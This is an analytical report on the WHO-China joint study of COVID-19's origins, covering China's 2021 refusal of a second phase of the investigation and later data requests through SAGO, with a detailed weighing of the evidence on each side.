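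The Chinese authorities had recorded 174 cases for December 2019. Laboratory tests had confirmed 100 of them, and doctors had diagnosed the other 74 from symptoms and other clinical signs. The first patient fell ill on 8 December and reported no contact with the Huanan market. Of the 168 patients with a known exposure history, 28 per cent had been only to the Huanan market, 23 per cent only to other markets, 5 per cent to both and 45 per cent to no market. Chinese clinicians had also reviewed three earlier suspected cases, from 1, 2 and 7 December, and ruled them out.

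These patients were the most valuable source for an inquiry into the virus's origin, because anything the earliest of them had in common might lead to the place or animal where the outbreak began. But the joint team wrote that the visit was too short to analyse the detailed data on them in depth. The visitors therefore endorsed a description of the first cases that they had not been able to check properly. The team recommended a full joint review and left open whether to interview the patients again.

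The international team asked whether people in Wuhan had bought more medicine for coughs and fevers in late 2019. It received one combined sales total for September to December in each of four years, which was too coarse to show a sudden rise in any one week, so it asked for weekly figures in its recommendations. It also suggested a further review of records from the clinics at the Military World Games, which had brought more than 9,000 participants to the city in October 2019.

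Greater openness in 2021 could not have filled some gaps in the evidence. Only two Wuhan hospitals contributed to the national system for tracking flu-like illness, and one of them treated children. The system had no adult samples from the city for the last three weeks of December 2019.

Blood donations offered a better chance. The Wuhan Blood Centre collected about 200,000 a year and stored a small portion of each for two years. The joint team recommended testing donations from September to December 2019 for antibodies. If the centre kept to its normal storage period, the earliest of those samples would have to be tested by September 2021.

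### The virus genomes

The molecular research group had more access to raw data. It looked at 13 patients who had fallen ill before 31 December 2019 and whose virus Chinese laboratories had sequenced. Several laboratories had often sequenced virus from the same patient, so they had submitted 29 sequences in total, and some from the same patient differed. The group obtained 26 sets of raw sequencing data, covering 12 of the patients, and analysed them all the same way.

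This changed some of the results. The genome submitted for one market vendor had contained three mutations, and all three disappeared. Such errors matter when scientists try to work out who infected whom from one or two differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. Outsiders could find the errors only because they had the original records as well as the finished sequences.

Eleven of the 13 patients had links to the Huanan market, and several had identical virus genomes, which would fit infection in a single cluster. Other early genomes from Wuhan were more varied, which suggested chains of infection that nobody had sampled. Most estimates dated the last common ancestor of the known viruses to between mid-November and early December 2019.

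Chinese researchers may have found these data easier to share because the finished genomes were already public and the raw files revealed little about any official's conduct. The joint study did include raw data in this one area, so the claim that China shared only summaries is too broad.

### The market and the animals

China CDC staff had begun sampling the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, the day the authorities closed it, and went in about 30 times over the next two months. They and others collected 923 environmental samples in and around the market and at other sites in Wuhan, and 73 tested positive. Of these, 69 came from the market or places connected with it, mostly from its western side. The virus had clearly been widespread there, but the samples could not show whether people or animals had brought it in.

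None of the 457 animal samples tested positive. They came from 188 animals, including stray cats and unsold frozen goods. Most were from rabbits, cats, snakes and hedgehogs. Raccoon dogs and civets do not appear by name in the list of species sampled, although the joint team regarded both as possible carriers of the virus from bats to people.

Chinese researchers had also tested more than 80,000 samples from livestock, poultry and wild animals across 31 provinces and found no positives. This is weaker evidence than the number of samples suggests. In one survey of 12,092 stored samples from 2018 and 2019, all but 499 came from pigs and poultry, which the joint team did not regard as susceptible to the virus. The team also cautioned that even large surveys could miss infected animals in such big populations.

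What the market sold is less certain than these counts suggest. According to the terms of reference that WHO and China agreed in July 2020, ten stallholders at the market were trading live wild animals in late December 2019, including foxes, raccoons and wild boar. Eight months later, the joint report also described ten stalls, but the only live animals it listed were snakes, salamanders and crocodiles. The team wrote that it found no verified reports of live mammals on sale around 2019.

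The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The later one relied on sales records and on market regulators, who also told the team that they had found no illegal wildlife trade. Traders who broke the law were unlikely to have recorded it, and regulators who had failed to notice would probably have been reluctant to say so. The international scientists could question the regulators but could not independently establish what animals had been in the cages. This problem would exist even if the virus had nothing to do with a laboratory, since a market outbreak could also embarrass officials.

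The supply records led to wildlife farms in Hubei and nine other provinces, including some where bats carry related coronaviruses. The joint team recommended tracing the animals back to those farms and testing the people who worked there. Between 4 and 6 February, while the visitors were still in the city, Chinese researchers tested 1,055 samples of imported frozen food from Wuhan's cold stores, and all were negative.

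### Inside the Wuhan Institute of Virology

Between 29 January and 4 February, the team visited two hospitals, two markets, the disease control centres for people and for animals, a neighbourhood community centre and an exhibition about the epidemic. Staff from an agricultural university, the blood centre and another hospital came to the team's hotel. The Huanan market had been closed for 13 months when the team saw it.

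The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February and, Reuters reported at the time, stayed for about three and a half hours. Its director, Wang Yanyi, gave a presentation on the institute, and Shi Zhengli, its leading researcher on bat coronaviruses, gave one on how scientists had identified the virus. The terms of reference had not listed any laboratory to visit, so the visit was a concession.

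Ben Embarek told the journal *Science* in February 2021 that pursuing the laboratory hypothesis further would require a formal audit, which his team had neither the mandate nor the tools to conduct.

### How the team ranked the four pathways

The joint team considered four ways the virus might have reached people. It rated each on a five-point scale, which it described as "arbitrary", from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". The ratings were not based on numerical probabilities.

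| Pathway | Rating | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bats or another reservoir through a second animal | Likely to very likely | Other viruses had spread this way, and bat viruses were decades of evolution away | Nobody had found an infected animal from before the outbreak |
| Directly from a reservoir animal | Possible to likely | Bats carry the closest known relatives | People seldom have contact with bats |
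| Through frozen or chilled food | Possible | The virus survives on frozen packaging | No conclusive evidence that food spreads it |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | Accidents happen, and a Wuhan laboratory had sequenced the closest known relative | Laboratories reported no such virus and no infected staff |

The team's definition of a laboratory incident covered accidental infection of staff. The team did not consider deliberate release, and it relied on other scientists' work to rule out deliberate engineering. It noted that the Wuhan disease control centre had moved its laboratory close to the Huanan market on 2 December 2019, about a week before the first recorded patient fell ill. The centre reported that there were no accidents during the move and that it had not worked on coronaviruses or other bat viruses.

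The joint report gave a laboratory origin the lowest rating on its likelihood scale, and much of the evidence for that rating came from the laboratories themselves. They reported that their staff had been healthy, that antibody tests had found no infections and that they had held no close relative of the virus before December 2019. These statements may all be true, but they are thin support for such a low rating. The team had asked for records of staff illness, and the report gives only the laboratories' conclusions.

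The joint report treated the frozen food theory more generously. It described the probability that frozen products were contaminated from an animal reservoir as "very low", and said that infection from such products would have been extraordinary in 2019, when the virus was not yet widespread. It still rated this pathway "possible". Chinese officials had promoted the theory, under which the virus could have come from abroad. Experts can reasonably disagree about how to rate rare events, but it is difficult to see how the same standard of evidence produced both ratings.

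The joint team also used the ratings to decide what further work to recommend. It proposed more research on the first three pathways, but for the laboratory pathway it recommended only regular internal reviews of high-security laboratories worldwide and follow-up of any new evidence. Ben Embarek announced the ratings in Wuhan on 9 February, and within days Tedros said that all hypotheses remained open.

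In an August 2021 documentary on the Danish channel TV 2, Ben Embarek said the Chinese experts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory leak in the report. The two sides were still arguing two days before the mission ended. By his account, Liang then agreed to include the hypothesis on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. Asked whether the Chinese side had also required the words "extremely unlikely", Ben Embarek said the team had chosen that category in the end, and that it did not mean impossible.

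His account is one participant's recollection six months later, but the published recommendations closely match it. He added that a laboratory worker who caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples would also fit the hypothesis of direct infection, and that he thought this scenario likely. The compromise shows that the rating was partly negotiated, so readers could not tell from it how the 17 international members would have voted alone or what they would have recommended. His account does not show that those members secretly believed in a leak.

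### The dispute over raw data

The argument began before the report appeared, when Dominic Dwyer, the Australian member of the team, told Reuters in mid-February that the team had asked for raw data on the 174 December patients and received a summary. He said that investigators normally work from anonymised line lists, which contain the questions each patient was asked and the answers. Without these lists, an outsider cannot tell whether an interviewer asked about one market or several, or how firmly a patient denied visiting any.

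Other members objected to the way newspapers had presented the dispute. Daszak, who led the international side of the animal and environment group, said he had found trust and openness among his Chinese colleagues and had obtained important new data. Thea Fischer, a Danish epidemiologist on the team, said heated arguments had been a sign of serious engagement. These statements are compatible with Dwyer's, because the groups had asked for different things and team members could have had good relations with Chinese colleagues who may have lacked the authority to hand over files.

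When WHO published the report on 30 March, Tedros gave member states his own assessment. He said the international scientists had told him of difficulties in getting raw data, and that he expected future studies to include "more timely and comprehensive data sharing". He did not believe the team had assessed a possible laboratory incident extensively enough, and he offered to send further missions with specialists. It was unusual for the head of the organisation that had convened the study to disagree publicly with one of its main conclusions on the day it came out.

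Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, issued a joint statement the same day. They supported further work on the virus's origins but complained that the study had been "significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples". Several of them had quarrelled with Beijing over other matters, so Chinese officials could present the statement as political. But Tedros, who had more reason than most to avoid a quarrel with China, had made a similar complaint about data.

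Liang replied at a press conference in Beijing on 31 March. He denied that China had withheld anything and said that experts from both sides had seen the same data. He said Chinese law prohibited copying or photographing some of it, but both sides could see the databases and materials while they analysed them together in Wuhan. He also rejected the complaint of delay, saying that both sides had needed to check each sentence, conclusion and piece of data before publication and had put quality first.

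This was the most substantial Chinese defence of the study, and it was partly right. Patient records are confidential in many countries, and Ben Embarek himself cited privacy law as one reason for the restrictions. A first joint visit rarely settles an outbreak's origin. The joint report also records new work that Chinese researchers did at the visitors' request.

But a visitor who looks at records in a meeting cannot easily search them for errors, try other definitions of a case or consult a colleague at home. Privacy law is also a weak explanation for withholding anonymised records, unless there were so few patients that readers could identify them anyway. Liang's account and Dwyer's can both be accurate if the Chinese team displayed some records and released only summaries. Judging by the joint report, the visitors never had enough time with the December cases to analyse them independently.

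### Where the study falls on the scale of access

The joint study was, as its name implied, a jointly run study, but the level of access varied with the subject.

| Subject | What the international team obtained | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records from before the outbreak | A say in the dates of the search, then the results | Jointly run study |
| Patients from December 2019 | Chinese analyses and, by Liang's account, sight of databases | Summaries, jointly discussed |
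| Early virus genomes | Raw sequencing data for 12 patients | Raw data |
| Market and animal samples | Results of tests that Chinese teams had run | Summaries, jointly discussed |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | A visit, presentations and answers to questions | Summaries |

The visitors did not independently choose what to examine in any of these areas. They could propose sites and people to interview, and the Chinese side accepted at least some of their proposals, but every visit needed prior agreement. China shared data most freely when the data had least to do with officials' decisions. For patient histories and laboratory records, which could have raised questions about when the authorities knew of the outbreak or whether someone had made a mistake, the visitors relied on what their hosts told them.

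This was nonetheless a clear softening from February 2020, when China refused Ben Embarek a visa and kept the mission out of the market and the institute. A year later, he led a team through both. The pandemic and the accusations against Beijing had become far worse in between, so the sequence does not fit an account in which China's position simply hardened.

The hopeful account fits the joint study better, but other conditions had also changed. China had brought its own epidemic under control, so officials no longer had an emergency to manage in Wuhan. Chinese researchers had had a year to prepare their results. WHO had accepted terms that gave China a say over the team and equal control over the findings. Pressure from other governments may have persuaded Beijing to admit investigators, but these terms made admitting them much less risky.

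The study also recorded what China's 17 experts had agreed to, which provides a basis for judging later answers. They endorsed recommendations for a full joint review of the December cases, tests on stored blood donations and further tracing at wildlife farms, but did not agree to any laboratory audit.

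## The refusal of a second phase in July 2021

On 22 July 2021 the Chinese government refused WHO's plan for a second phase of research into the origin of the virus. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of the National Health Commission, told reporters in Beijing that parts of the plan went against common sense and science, and that the search should move on to other countries. Beijing had more than one reason to refuse. WHO was asking for more than it had in 2020, and its request came about seven weeks after the US president publicly told his intelligence agencies to look again at a possible laboratory leak.

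### From the joint report to WHO's proposal

The laboratory hypothesis, which the joint report had rated extremely unlikely, returned to the news in May. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to undisclosed US intelligence, three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had been ill enough to go to hospital in November 2019. Axios' *Biden asks intelligence community to intensify investigation of COVID origins* (2021) credited this story with reviving the debate. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later concluded in its *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* that the illnesses could not show how the pandemic began, and that even a confirmed hospital admission would not prove that a researcher had had COVID-19.

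On 26 May President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report back to him. *Statement by President Joe Biden on the Investigation into the Origins* (Biden, 2021) disclosed that two agencies leaned towards an infected animal and one towards a laboratory accident, none with high confidence, while most thought they had too little information to choose. Biden asked for a list of specific questions for China and promised to work with "like-minded partners" to press China to take part in a full international investigation. He regretted the failure to get "our inspectors" into the country in early 2020.

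The Associated Press (2021) reported that Biden's administration had spent months playing down the laboratory theory, and that he ordered the review partly to head off Republican complaints that he had not been tough enough on China. Chinese officials therefore had some grounds for calling the review political. But WHO's director-general, Tedros, had said in March, before Biden's order, that the joint team had not assessed a laboratory incident extensively enough.

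Chinese experts sent WHO their own plan for the next phase on 4 July. WHO's proposal reached governments by circular letter in the week of 12 July, and on 15 July China and several other states wrote to Tedros, apparently to complain that the subject had become political. *Tedros to China* (Ravelo, 2021) reported the same day that Tedros was asking China to share its raw data. He presented the proposal to member states on 16 July. *WHO eyes China lab audits next in Covid-19 origin probe* (The Vibes, 2021) reported that he considered the earlier push to rule out a laboratory leak "premature".

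### What WHO asked for

In his remarks to member states, Tedros (2021) listed five areas of work:

- integrated studies of people, wildlife, farmed and captive animals, and the environment;
- studies in the areas with the earliest signs of the virus, and in neighbouring areas where animals carry related coronaviruses;
- studies of animal markets in and around Wuhan, including the animals sold at the Huanan market;
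- tracing of those animals to their sources, with more work on early cases and early virus sequences;
- audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first known cases.

Much of this continued the joint study, and China's 17 experts had already endorsed some of it.

| | Joint study | Second phase, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Early patients, virus genomes, markets and animals, with one visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology | The same subjects, with audits of laboratories and research institutions |
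| Place | Wuhan, with later work possible elsewhere in China and abroad | Wuhan and its surroundings, and other areas with early signs of the virus or related viruses in animals |
| Data | Mostly Chinese analyses, with raw sequencing data for 12 patients | "All relevant data" |
| Control | Two teams of equal size, which both had to approve every output | WHO to write the plans, in consultation with member states and scientists |

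The audits would have changed the investigation's subject the most. An audit is the highest level of access, and China had granted the institute's visitors little more than presentations and answers to questions. Tedros did not say which laboratories he meant, which records auditors would read or who the auditors would be, and WHO had not yet written the terms of reference.

WHO's request for data repeated one that China had already turned down. WHO (2021) said in a statement on 12 August that the next studies would re-examine raw data from the earliest cases and blood from possible cases in 2019. Neither subject was new, since the joint team had recommended a full joint review of the early case data and had wanted stored blood donations tested, but China had never agreed to hand over the records.

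China would also have less control over the second phase than it had over the joint study, in which Chinese scientists made up half of the team and could keep any finding out of the report. For the second phase, WHO's secretariat would consult China as one of its member states. Tedros also announced the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a permanent panel that would have a "vital role" in it. Governments could nominate candidates for the panel, but WHO would choose among them. Tedros did not promise China half of the team again, though China could still refuse to let anyone in.

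### Zeng's press conference

Zeng objected mainly to the laboratory hypothesis. *Virus probe political and biased, says national health body* (Zhang, 2021) reports that he said he was "very shocked" to find that the plan made a leak caused by Chinese breaches of laboratory rules one of its major research objectives. In his remarks of 16 July, Tedros mentioned audits but not any breach of rules. Zeng may have been describing the circular letter, or he may have inferred this from a plan to audit the laboratories of one city.

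He and his colleagues then defended the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They said it had never designed, made or leaked the virus, that none of its staff or graduate students had caught it, and that it had done no "gain-of-function" research on coronaviruses (experiments that make a virus more dangerous or give it new abilities). Yuan Zhiming, who ran the high-security laboratory in Wuhan, addressed a theory that linked the virus to a mine in Yunnan province where workers had fallen ill in 2012. He said the institute had found no bat coronavirus in the workers' blood. The closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2, which shares 96.2 per cent of its genome, had been collected at the same place, but later.

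Liang Wannian, the Chinese leader of the joint study, repeated his 31 March defence that the foreign visitors could look at the patients' raw data but not copy them. Xinhua's *China urges tracing COVID-19 origin in multiple countries* (2021) also reports his claim that they had accepted this as normal international practice. He says in Wang and Zhang (2021), *Officials, experts discuss issues raised in Western media*, that Chinese law did not allow anyone to take such personal data abroad.

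Liang Wannian later gave the Chinese-language *Global Times* a slightly different reason. In *《环球时报》专访中国-世卫联合专家组中方组长梁万年*, Cao and Chen quote him as saying that his team had shown the records one by one but refused to provide copies because the patients had not consented. If consent was the obstacle, officials could have asked the patients for it, and neither reason fully explains why they did not release anonymised records.

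Zeng also had to explain why some virus sequences were missing from an international database. Researchers at Wuhan University had uploaded them in March 2020 and later asked the database's managers to delete them. He said the researchers had no longer needed them there for a journal article and had recently placed the data from 61 samples in a public Chinese database. He called the American researcher who had accused them of withholding data a conspiracy theorist. But the data did become public again, apparently after that accusation, which is a small example of criticism leading to more access.

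Zeng proposed replacing WHO's plan with a search for early cases and animal hosts in several countries. He said investigators should not repeat work that had already reached a clear conclusion in China. Xinmin Evening News' *新冠病毒由实验室引入“极不可能”* (2021) has the fullest version of his remarks on procedure. He argued that the joint study had proved the need for WHO and the host country to agree fully before work begins, partly out of respect for sovereign states. He called on WHO to consider the proposal that Chinese experts had submitted on 4 July.

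At the end of August, in Global Times' *Chinese leader of WHO-China joint expert team says 2nd-stage probe should focus*, Liang described what China wanted. WHO would examine reports of earlier cases abroad and organise studies wherever sewage, blood or tissue from before the end of 2019 had tested positive. It would also investigate the companies that had supplied frozen food to the Huanan market. Experts would assess gene-editing techniques around the world to determine whether someone could have made the virus. Members of the joint study would take part again.

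This was a substantial research programme, and it did not exclude laboratories altogether. At the press conference, Liang had suggested that any country that wanted further study of a possible leak should visit laboratories similar to Wuhan's that no one had yet investigated. He was treating the joint team's short visit to the Wuhan institute as an investigation.

### The case for Beijing's position

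China had good procedural grounds for objecting. It had accepted a joint study, and its experts had negotiated the recommendations line by line. WHO's secretariat then added audits in Wuhan, which the team had not recommended. WHO had chosen the international scientists, who rated a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, and Zeng told CCTV+ (2021) that everyone should respect their conclusions. Liang said that the team had agreed to do no more work on the laboratory hypothesis without new evidence. The report of three sick researchers was new but proved little.

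WHO answered that it had reviewed the joint report and found too little evidence to rule out any hypothesis. This was a reasonable view, because the low rating for a leak relied heavily on the laboratories' own accounts of themselves. Chinese officials also overstated that rating. The China Project's *COVID origins* notes that the foreign ministry had said the joint report "basically ruled out" a leak.

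The joint report was an even weaker basis for refusing the rest of the plan. It had recommended more work on the December patients, the blood donations and the wildlife farms, and its conclusions on these subjects were not clear enough to make that work repetitive. If Beijing wanted WHO to follow the report, it had reason to accept most of what Tedros proposed and reject only the audits.

Beijing also relied on WHA73.1, the Assembly resolution of May 2020, which asked WHO to identify the "zoonotic" source of the virus. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Briefing on COVID-19 Origin-Tracing* (2021), Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told diplomats on 13 August that scientists should look for that source and for the route from animals to people, and that China opposed any origins research that went against the resolution. The resolution neither requested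 nor forbade audits. Its vague language, which had helped bring China into the consensus, also helped China resist WHO.

The call to search in other countries was scientifically reasonable, partly because the bats that carry related viruses live in several Asian countries. WHO was already following up reports of early infections elsewhere. In Italy, researchers had found signs of the virus in blood samples from before the known pandemic, and WHO arranged for international laboratories to retest the samples blind. The Italians shared their raw data and let samples leave the country. WHO cited this as an example of what it was asking of every country, including China.

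The Italian case shows that WHO was not looking only at China. Italy gave outsiders a level of access that China refused, but nobody was accusing Italy of causing the pandemic, and the researchers who opened their samples had made the claim themselves. Some of the other evidence that Chinese officials cited was less relevant. Foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that at least five American states had infections before the first officially confirmed US case. Doctors confirmed that case only in January 2020, so an infection a few weeks earlier could still have come after the outbreak in Wuhan began.

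### The Fort Detrick demand

On the day of Zeng's press conference, Zhao called on WHO to thoroughly investigate Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. He cited the base's history of safety breaches and also demanded answers about more than 200 American biological laboratories overseas (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2021*, 2021).

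Wu (2021), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, argued in a commentary the next day that investigators should go to Fort Detrick first. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had ordered the base to stop most of its laboratory work in 2019. Around the same time, residents of two nearby care homes had come down with an unexplained respiratory illness, and Maryland had reported a rise in lung disease linked to vaping. These events were close together in time and place, but Wu cited no sample that contained the virus. The events would not have justified an inquiry by the standard of evidence that Zeng applied to Wuhan.

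The argument is better as a demand for equal treatment. The United States wanted access to Chinese laboratories, so it was fair to ask what access it would allow to its own. It did allow some. Every two years, WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold the world's remaining stocks of smallpox virus, one at the CDC and one in Russia, and publishes its reports. In August, WHO mentioned these inspections as an example of the mechanisms it already had. Rival powers can evidently let WHO into sensitive laboratories, but these inspections are verification under a standing arrangement that applies to both countries, without any accusation against either, whereas an audit in Wuhan would have been part of an inquiry.

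Zhao did not offer to open the Wuhan laboratories in return for access to Fort Detrick. Such an offer would have resembled the reciprocal inspections of AI companies that some writers hope the two countries will accept. Without it, Zhao was mainly answering one accusation with another. Liang was more cautious when the *Global Times* asked him about an American investigation, saying only that scientists should investigate wherever there was evidence.

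### Four explanations

Governments seldom give their real reasons for refusing an inquiry, so the explanations have to be judged by what else they predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The accusation hardened Beijing | Resistance grows after the accusation, and China withdraws things it had already accepted |
| Beijing had something to hide | Resistance starts before the accusation, is strongest over the most revealing records, and survives changes in the terms |
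| Rivalry with Washington made concessions costly | Neutral bodies get more than the United States or its allies, and access falls when relations worsen |
| Beijing refuses inquiries that it does not co-direct | China accepts joint work and rejects outside control, whatever the severity of the crisis |

Several well-known facts fit all of these explanations. A government would complain about politics and point to other countries and Fort Detrick whether it resented an unfair accusation or had a secret. Withholding the patients' records could equally reflect guilt, fear of giving the United States something to use against China, or a habit of keeping data from foreigners.

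Beijing placed research on the virus under political control in early 2020, and by February 2021 it was withholding the patients' raw data. According to Peter Ben Embarek, the Chinese experts on the joint team had also resisted any specific studies of a laboratory leak. All this happened before Biden's order of May 2021, so that order cannot have created China's resistance to a laboratory audit, although earlier American accusations may have contributed.

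The proposal of 4 July also shows that China wanted to move the search abroad before WHO announced any audits. The terms of reference of July 2020 had already allowed for work in other countries, so Zeng's answer was close to a position that Beijing had held for a year. But it came after Biden's order, and pressure from Washington may have made Chinese officials less willing to do further work in China.

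Beijing's rejection of the whole plan is the best evidence that its position hardened. In March, its experts had endorsed more work on the December patients and the wildlife trade. Tedros had left the terms open and offered to consult member states, so Beijing could have negotiated over the audits and pressed for another joint team. It had benefited from a similar negotiation in July 2020. That it refused in public suggests that something besides control over the inquiry mattered, and by then a concession would have looked like a victory for Biden.

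Even this evidence is mixed. Global Times' *Suspicions Hover over COVID-19 Origins Search in US* (2021) reports that Mike Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, said soon afterwards that Chinese colleagues were carrying out some of the studies recommended in the joint report and that WHO was still consulting China. If so, China was still doing some of the research itself but had declined to place it under WHO's new plan, which fits the fourth explanation rather well.

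Rivalry with the United States explains less of the change between January and July. Relations were already poor when China admitted the joint team. The second request also came from WHO, which Beijing had preferred to Australia in 2020, yet China refused it after accepting the first. China and some other states argued that WHO was now acting under political pressure, which would support the rivalry explanation. However, Tedros had raised the same doubts in March, when the Biden administration was still playing down the lab-leak theory.

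Rivalry probably affected how Beijing fought the proposal. Zhao shifted attention to Fort Detrick, and more than 160 diplomats and representatives of international organisations attended Ma's briefing in August. Russia's ambassador said there that WHO should stay within the mandate its members had given it, and Somalia's ambassador praised the joint report. A broad coalition had made it awkward for China to stay outside the consensus in May 2020, but in 2021 China could point to supporters of its own. Refusing was therefore less isolating than the hopeful view of a crisis would predict.

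Chinese officials' statements about control match their conduct since the start of the pandemic. Ma called it "very important" that WHO decide any plan involving a particular country through consultation with that country. Zeng had made the same point in July. These statements alone would prove little, because sovereignty is a more respectable reason to give than fear of embarrassment. But Beijing had insisted on approving the members of the joint team, and in February 2020 it had kept WHO's visitors away from sensitive sites that it had not approved them to visit.

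The joint study gave China an equal say, but its visiting experts still left without the patients' raw data. It seems that China would not accept an inquiry without shared control, and that even with shared control it withheld the records most likely to embarrass someone. An offer of jointly run audits in both China and the United States would have tested this better than WHO's proposal did.

On balance, China's demand for control best explains the pattern of its decisions from early 2020, and the accusations and rivalry probably explain why it refused so completely in July 2021. This judgement rests on a few decisions by one government over 18 months. If it is right, the severity of the crisis mattered less than either the hopeful view or the hardening view suggests. Tedros put the death toll at 4 million when he made his request, yet China's main condition for cooperation was much the same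 as a year earlier.

### Refusal and the origin of the virus

Whether Beijing was hiding something is harder to test, because it could have been hiding many things, including a laboratory leak, illegal wildlife sales, careless work at an institute that had caused no outbreak, and officials' slowness in reporting the first cases. By August 2021 scientists had published evidence that Wuhan's markets had sold live raccoon dogs and civets, although the joint study had found no verified reports of live mammals on sale at Huanan. Tracing the virus to one of those animals would also have embarrassed the regulators.

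According to ODNI, the Wuhan institute collected eight other coronaviruses from the Yunnan mine in 2015 and did not fully disclose them until 2021, though its scientists sometimes discussed unpublished work in talks and interviews. This delay is a good reason to want an audit, but it is not evidence that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, and ODNI had no indication that it did.

The review Biden had ordered left the intelligence agencies divided over the virus's origin. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, published on 27 August, reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured, with low confidence, infection from an animal. One agency favoured, with moderate confidence, a laboratory-associated incident, and analysts at three others could not agree. The agencies broadly agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials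 had not known of it before the outbreak. They thought a firm answer would probably require China's cooperation.

Zeng objected that intelligence agencies, rather than medical institutions, had produced the report, according to China's National Health Commission's *Nation backs deeper study of COVID-19 origins, not shifting blame* (2021). The review is still disputed in the United States. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released files in June 2026 that she said showed improper links between Anthony Fauci, a former top US health official, and the intelligence reviews. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origins. Nobody had independently verified the files, and the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

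The 2021 review attributed China's obstruction partly to frustration at foreign political pressure and partly to the government's uncertainty about where an investigation could lead. The agencies also thought that if there had been a laboratory accident, Chinese officials probably did not know about it in the first months. If the agencies were right, officials may have refused an audit because they were unsure what it would find.

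The refusal is not evidence of a laboratory origin. It would be evidence of a leak only if Beijing was more likely to refuse after a leak than after an infection from an animal. Officials who did not know which had happened would have made the same decision in either case. They may have learned more by July 2021, but they had refused similar access before and had other reasons to refuse it again.

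## Requests and answers since 2021

China's refusal continued after WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023. In March 2026, WHO was still asking China for laboratory records and details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. Chinese scientists shared some results in those years, including market data that became the best available evidence for an animal origin. But the government's position became firmer, and in April 2025 it declared China's part of the search finished.

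### An advisory group without powers

After Beijing turned down the second phase, WHO worked mainly through its new advisory group, SAGO. Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), the group's main jobs were to help WHO write a general framework for studying where new pathogens come from, and to evaluate the evidence on SARS-CoV-2 and recommend further studies. Members could join a mission if WHO asked them to, but they had no right to demand records or enter a site. Their recommendations did not bind WHO, which also decided whether to publish their reports.

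China had much less influence over SAGO's findings than over the joint study's. WHO chose SAGO's members after an open call, and they served as individuals who could not take instructions from a government. They normally decided by consensus, but any minority view went into the record, so no member could block a finding. However, China had made no commitments to the group. SAGO was free to write its own findings but had to get most of its evidence from journals, whereas the joint study had given outsiders some access and an equal share of control.

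WHO appointed 27 members from 27 countries to SAGO, including Yungui Yang, deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, and Thea Fischer, the Danish epidemiologist who had been on the joint team. By June 2025 the group had met 52 times. Its main report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), nonetheless states that SAGO "did not have access to original raw data from any source".

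### What WHO asked for and what it got

SAGO published its first findings on 9 June 2022. It recommended on-site assessments of laboratories in and around Wuhan, including interviews with staff and a review of their inventories, safety records and sick leave in 2019. WHO wrote to the Chinese government asking for audits, documents and interviews at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. The government refused and proposed similar investigations in other countries whose laboratories had worked on coronaviruses. Zeng Yixin and his colleagues had given much the same answer in July 2021.

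WHO and its advisers also made requests that did not concern the laboratories. The table shows the status of the main requests and recommendations when SAGO reported again on 27 June 2025.

| Request or recommendation | What China supplied |
|---|---|
| Audits, safety documents and staff health records from Wuhan's laboratories | Verbal assurances from the Wuhan Institute of Virology that it followed proper procedures |
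| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | Nothing |
| The species, numbers and sources of animals sold in Wuhan's markets | No precise information |
| Tests on blood donated in Wuhan before the outbreak | Published results for 43,850 samples, all negative |
| Tests on wild and farmed animals | A presentation on 32,479 samples, all negative |
| Full genetic data from the Huanan market swabs | The data, more than three years after the first swabs |

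Researchers studying early cases had already uploaded the 508 sequences in a usable form to a national data centre in China, and WHO's secretariat asked the centre for access. China had shared similar data with the joint team in 2021, so embarrassment is a less likely explanation for refusing access to these sequences than for refusing to open laboratories, unless officials worried about what earlier or more varied sequences might reveal.

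China's record was better on the blood donations. Chinese scientists tested the stored samples and found no antibodies to the virus in blood from 32,484 donors, which is good evidence that it had not spread widely in Wuhan before December 2019. According to WHO, the recommendation was for Chinese and foreign laboratories to do the testing, but outsiders received only a published result.

SAGO learned less from the animal tests. In January 2022 scientists from the Beijing Institute of Genomics and a clinical laboratory centre reported that they had found no trace of the virus in 218 species from 18 provinces. They did not explain how they had chosen the animals or where the farms were. SAGO thought it unlikely that people in mainland China had never passed the virus to an animal, since other countries had recorded hundreds of outbreaks in mink, deer, cats and other species. The Chinese tests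 may have missed infected animals, but SAGO could not check without details of the sampling.

Most of these answers counted as summaries on the scale of access. China kept talking to WHO and let its scientists present their work, so it did not withdraw completely. But it did not allow SAGO the kind of joint work it had permitted in early 2021, and it made no concessions on laboratories.

### The Huanan market sequences

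China CDC staff began swabbing the Huanan market in January 2020 and described the results in a 2022 preprint (a paper released before peer review). As in the joint report, some swabs contained the virus but no animal samples did. The staff confirmed in the preprint that they had tested no raccoon dogs.

The swabs had picked up other genetic material along with the virus. Sequencing everything in a sample, whatever species it comes from, produces metagenomic data, which can show which animals have been near a stall. China CDC had not released these data with its preprint. In early 2023 they appeared briefly on GISAID, a database where scientists share virus genomes, and researchers from several countries downloaded them. Access closed soon afterwards, apparently so that China CDC could update the files.

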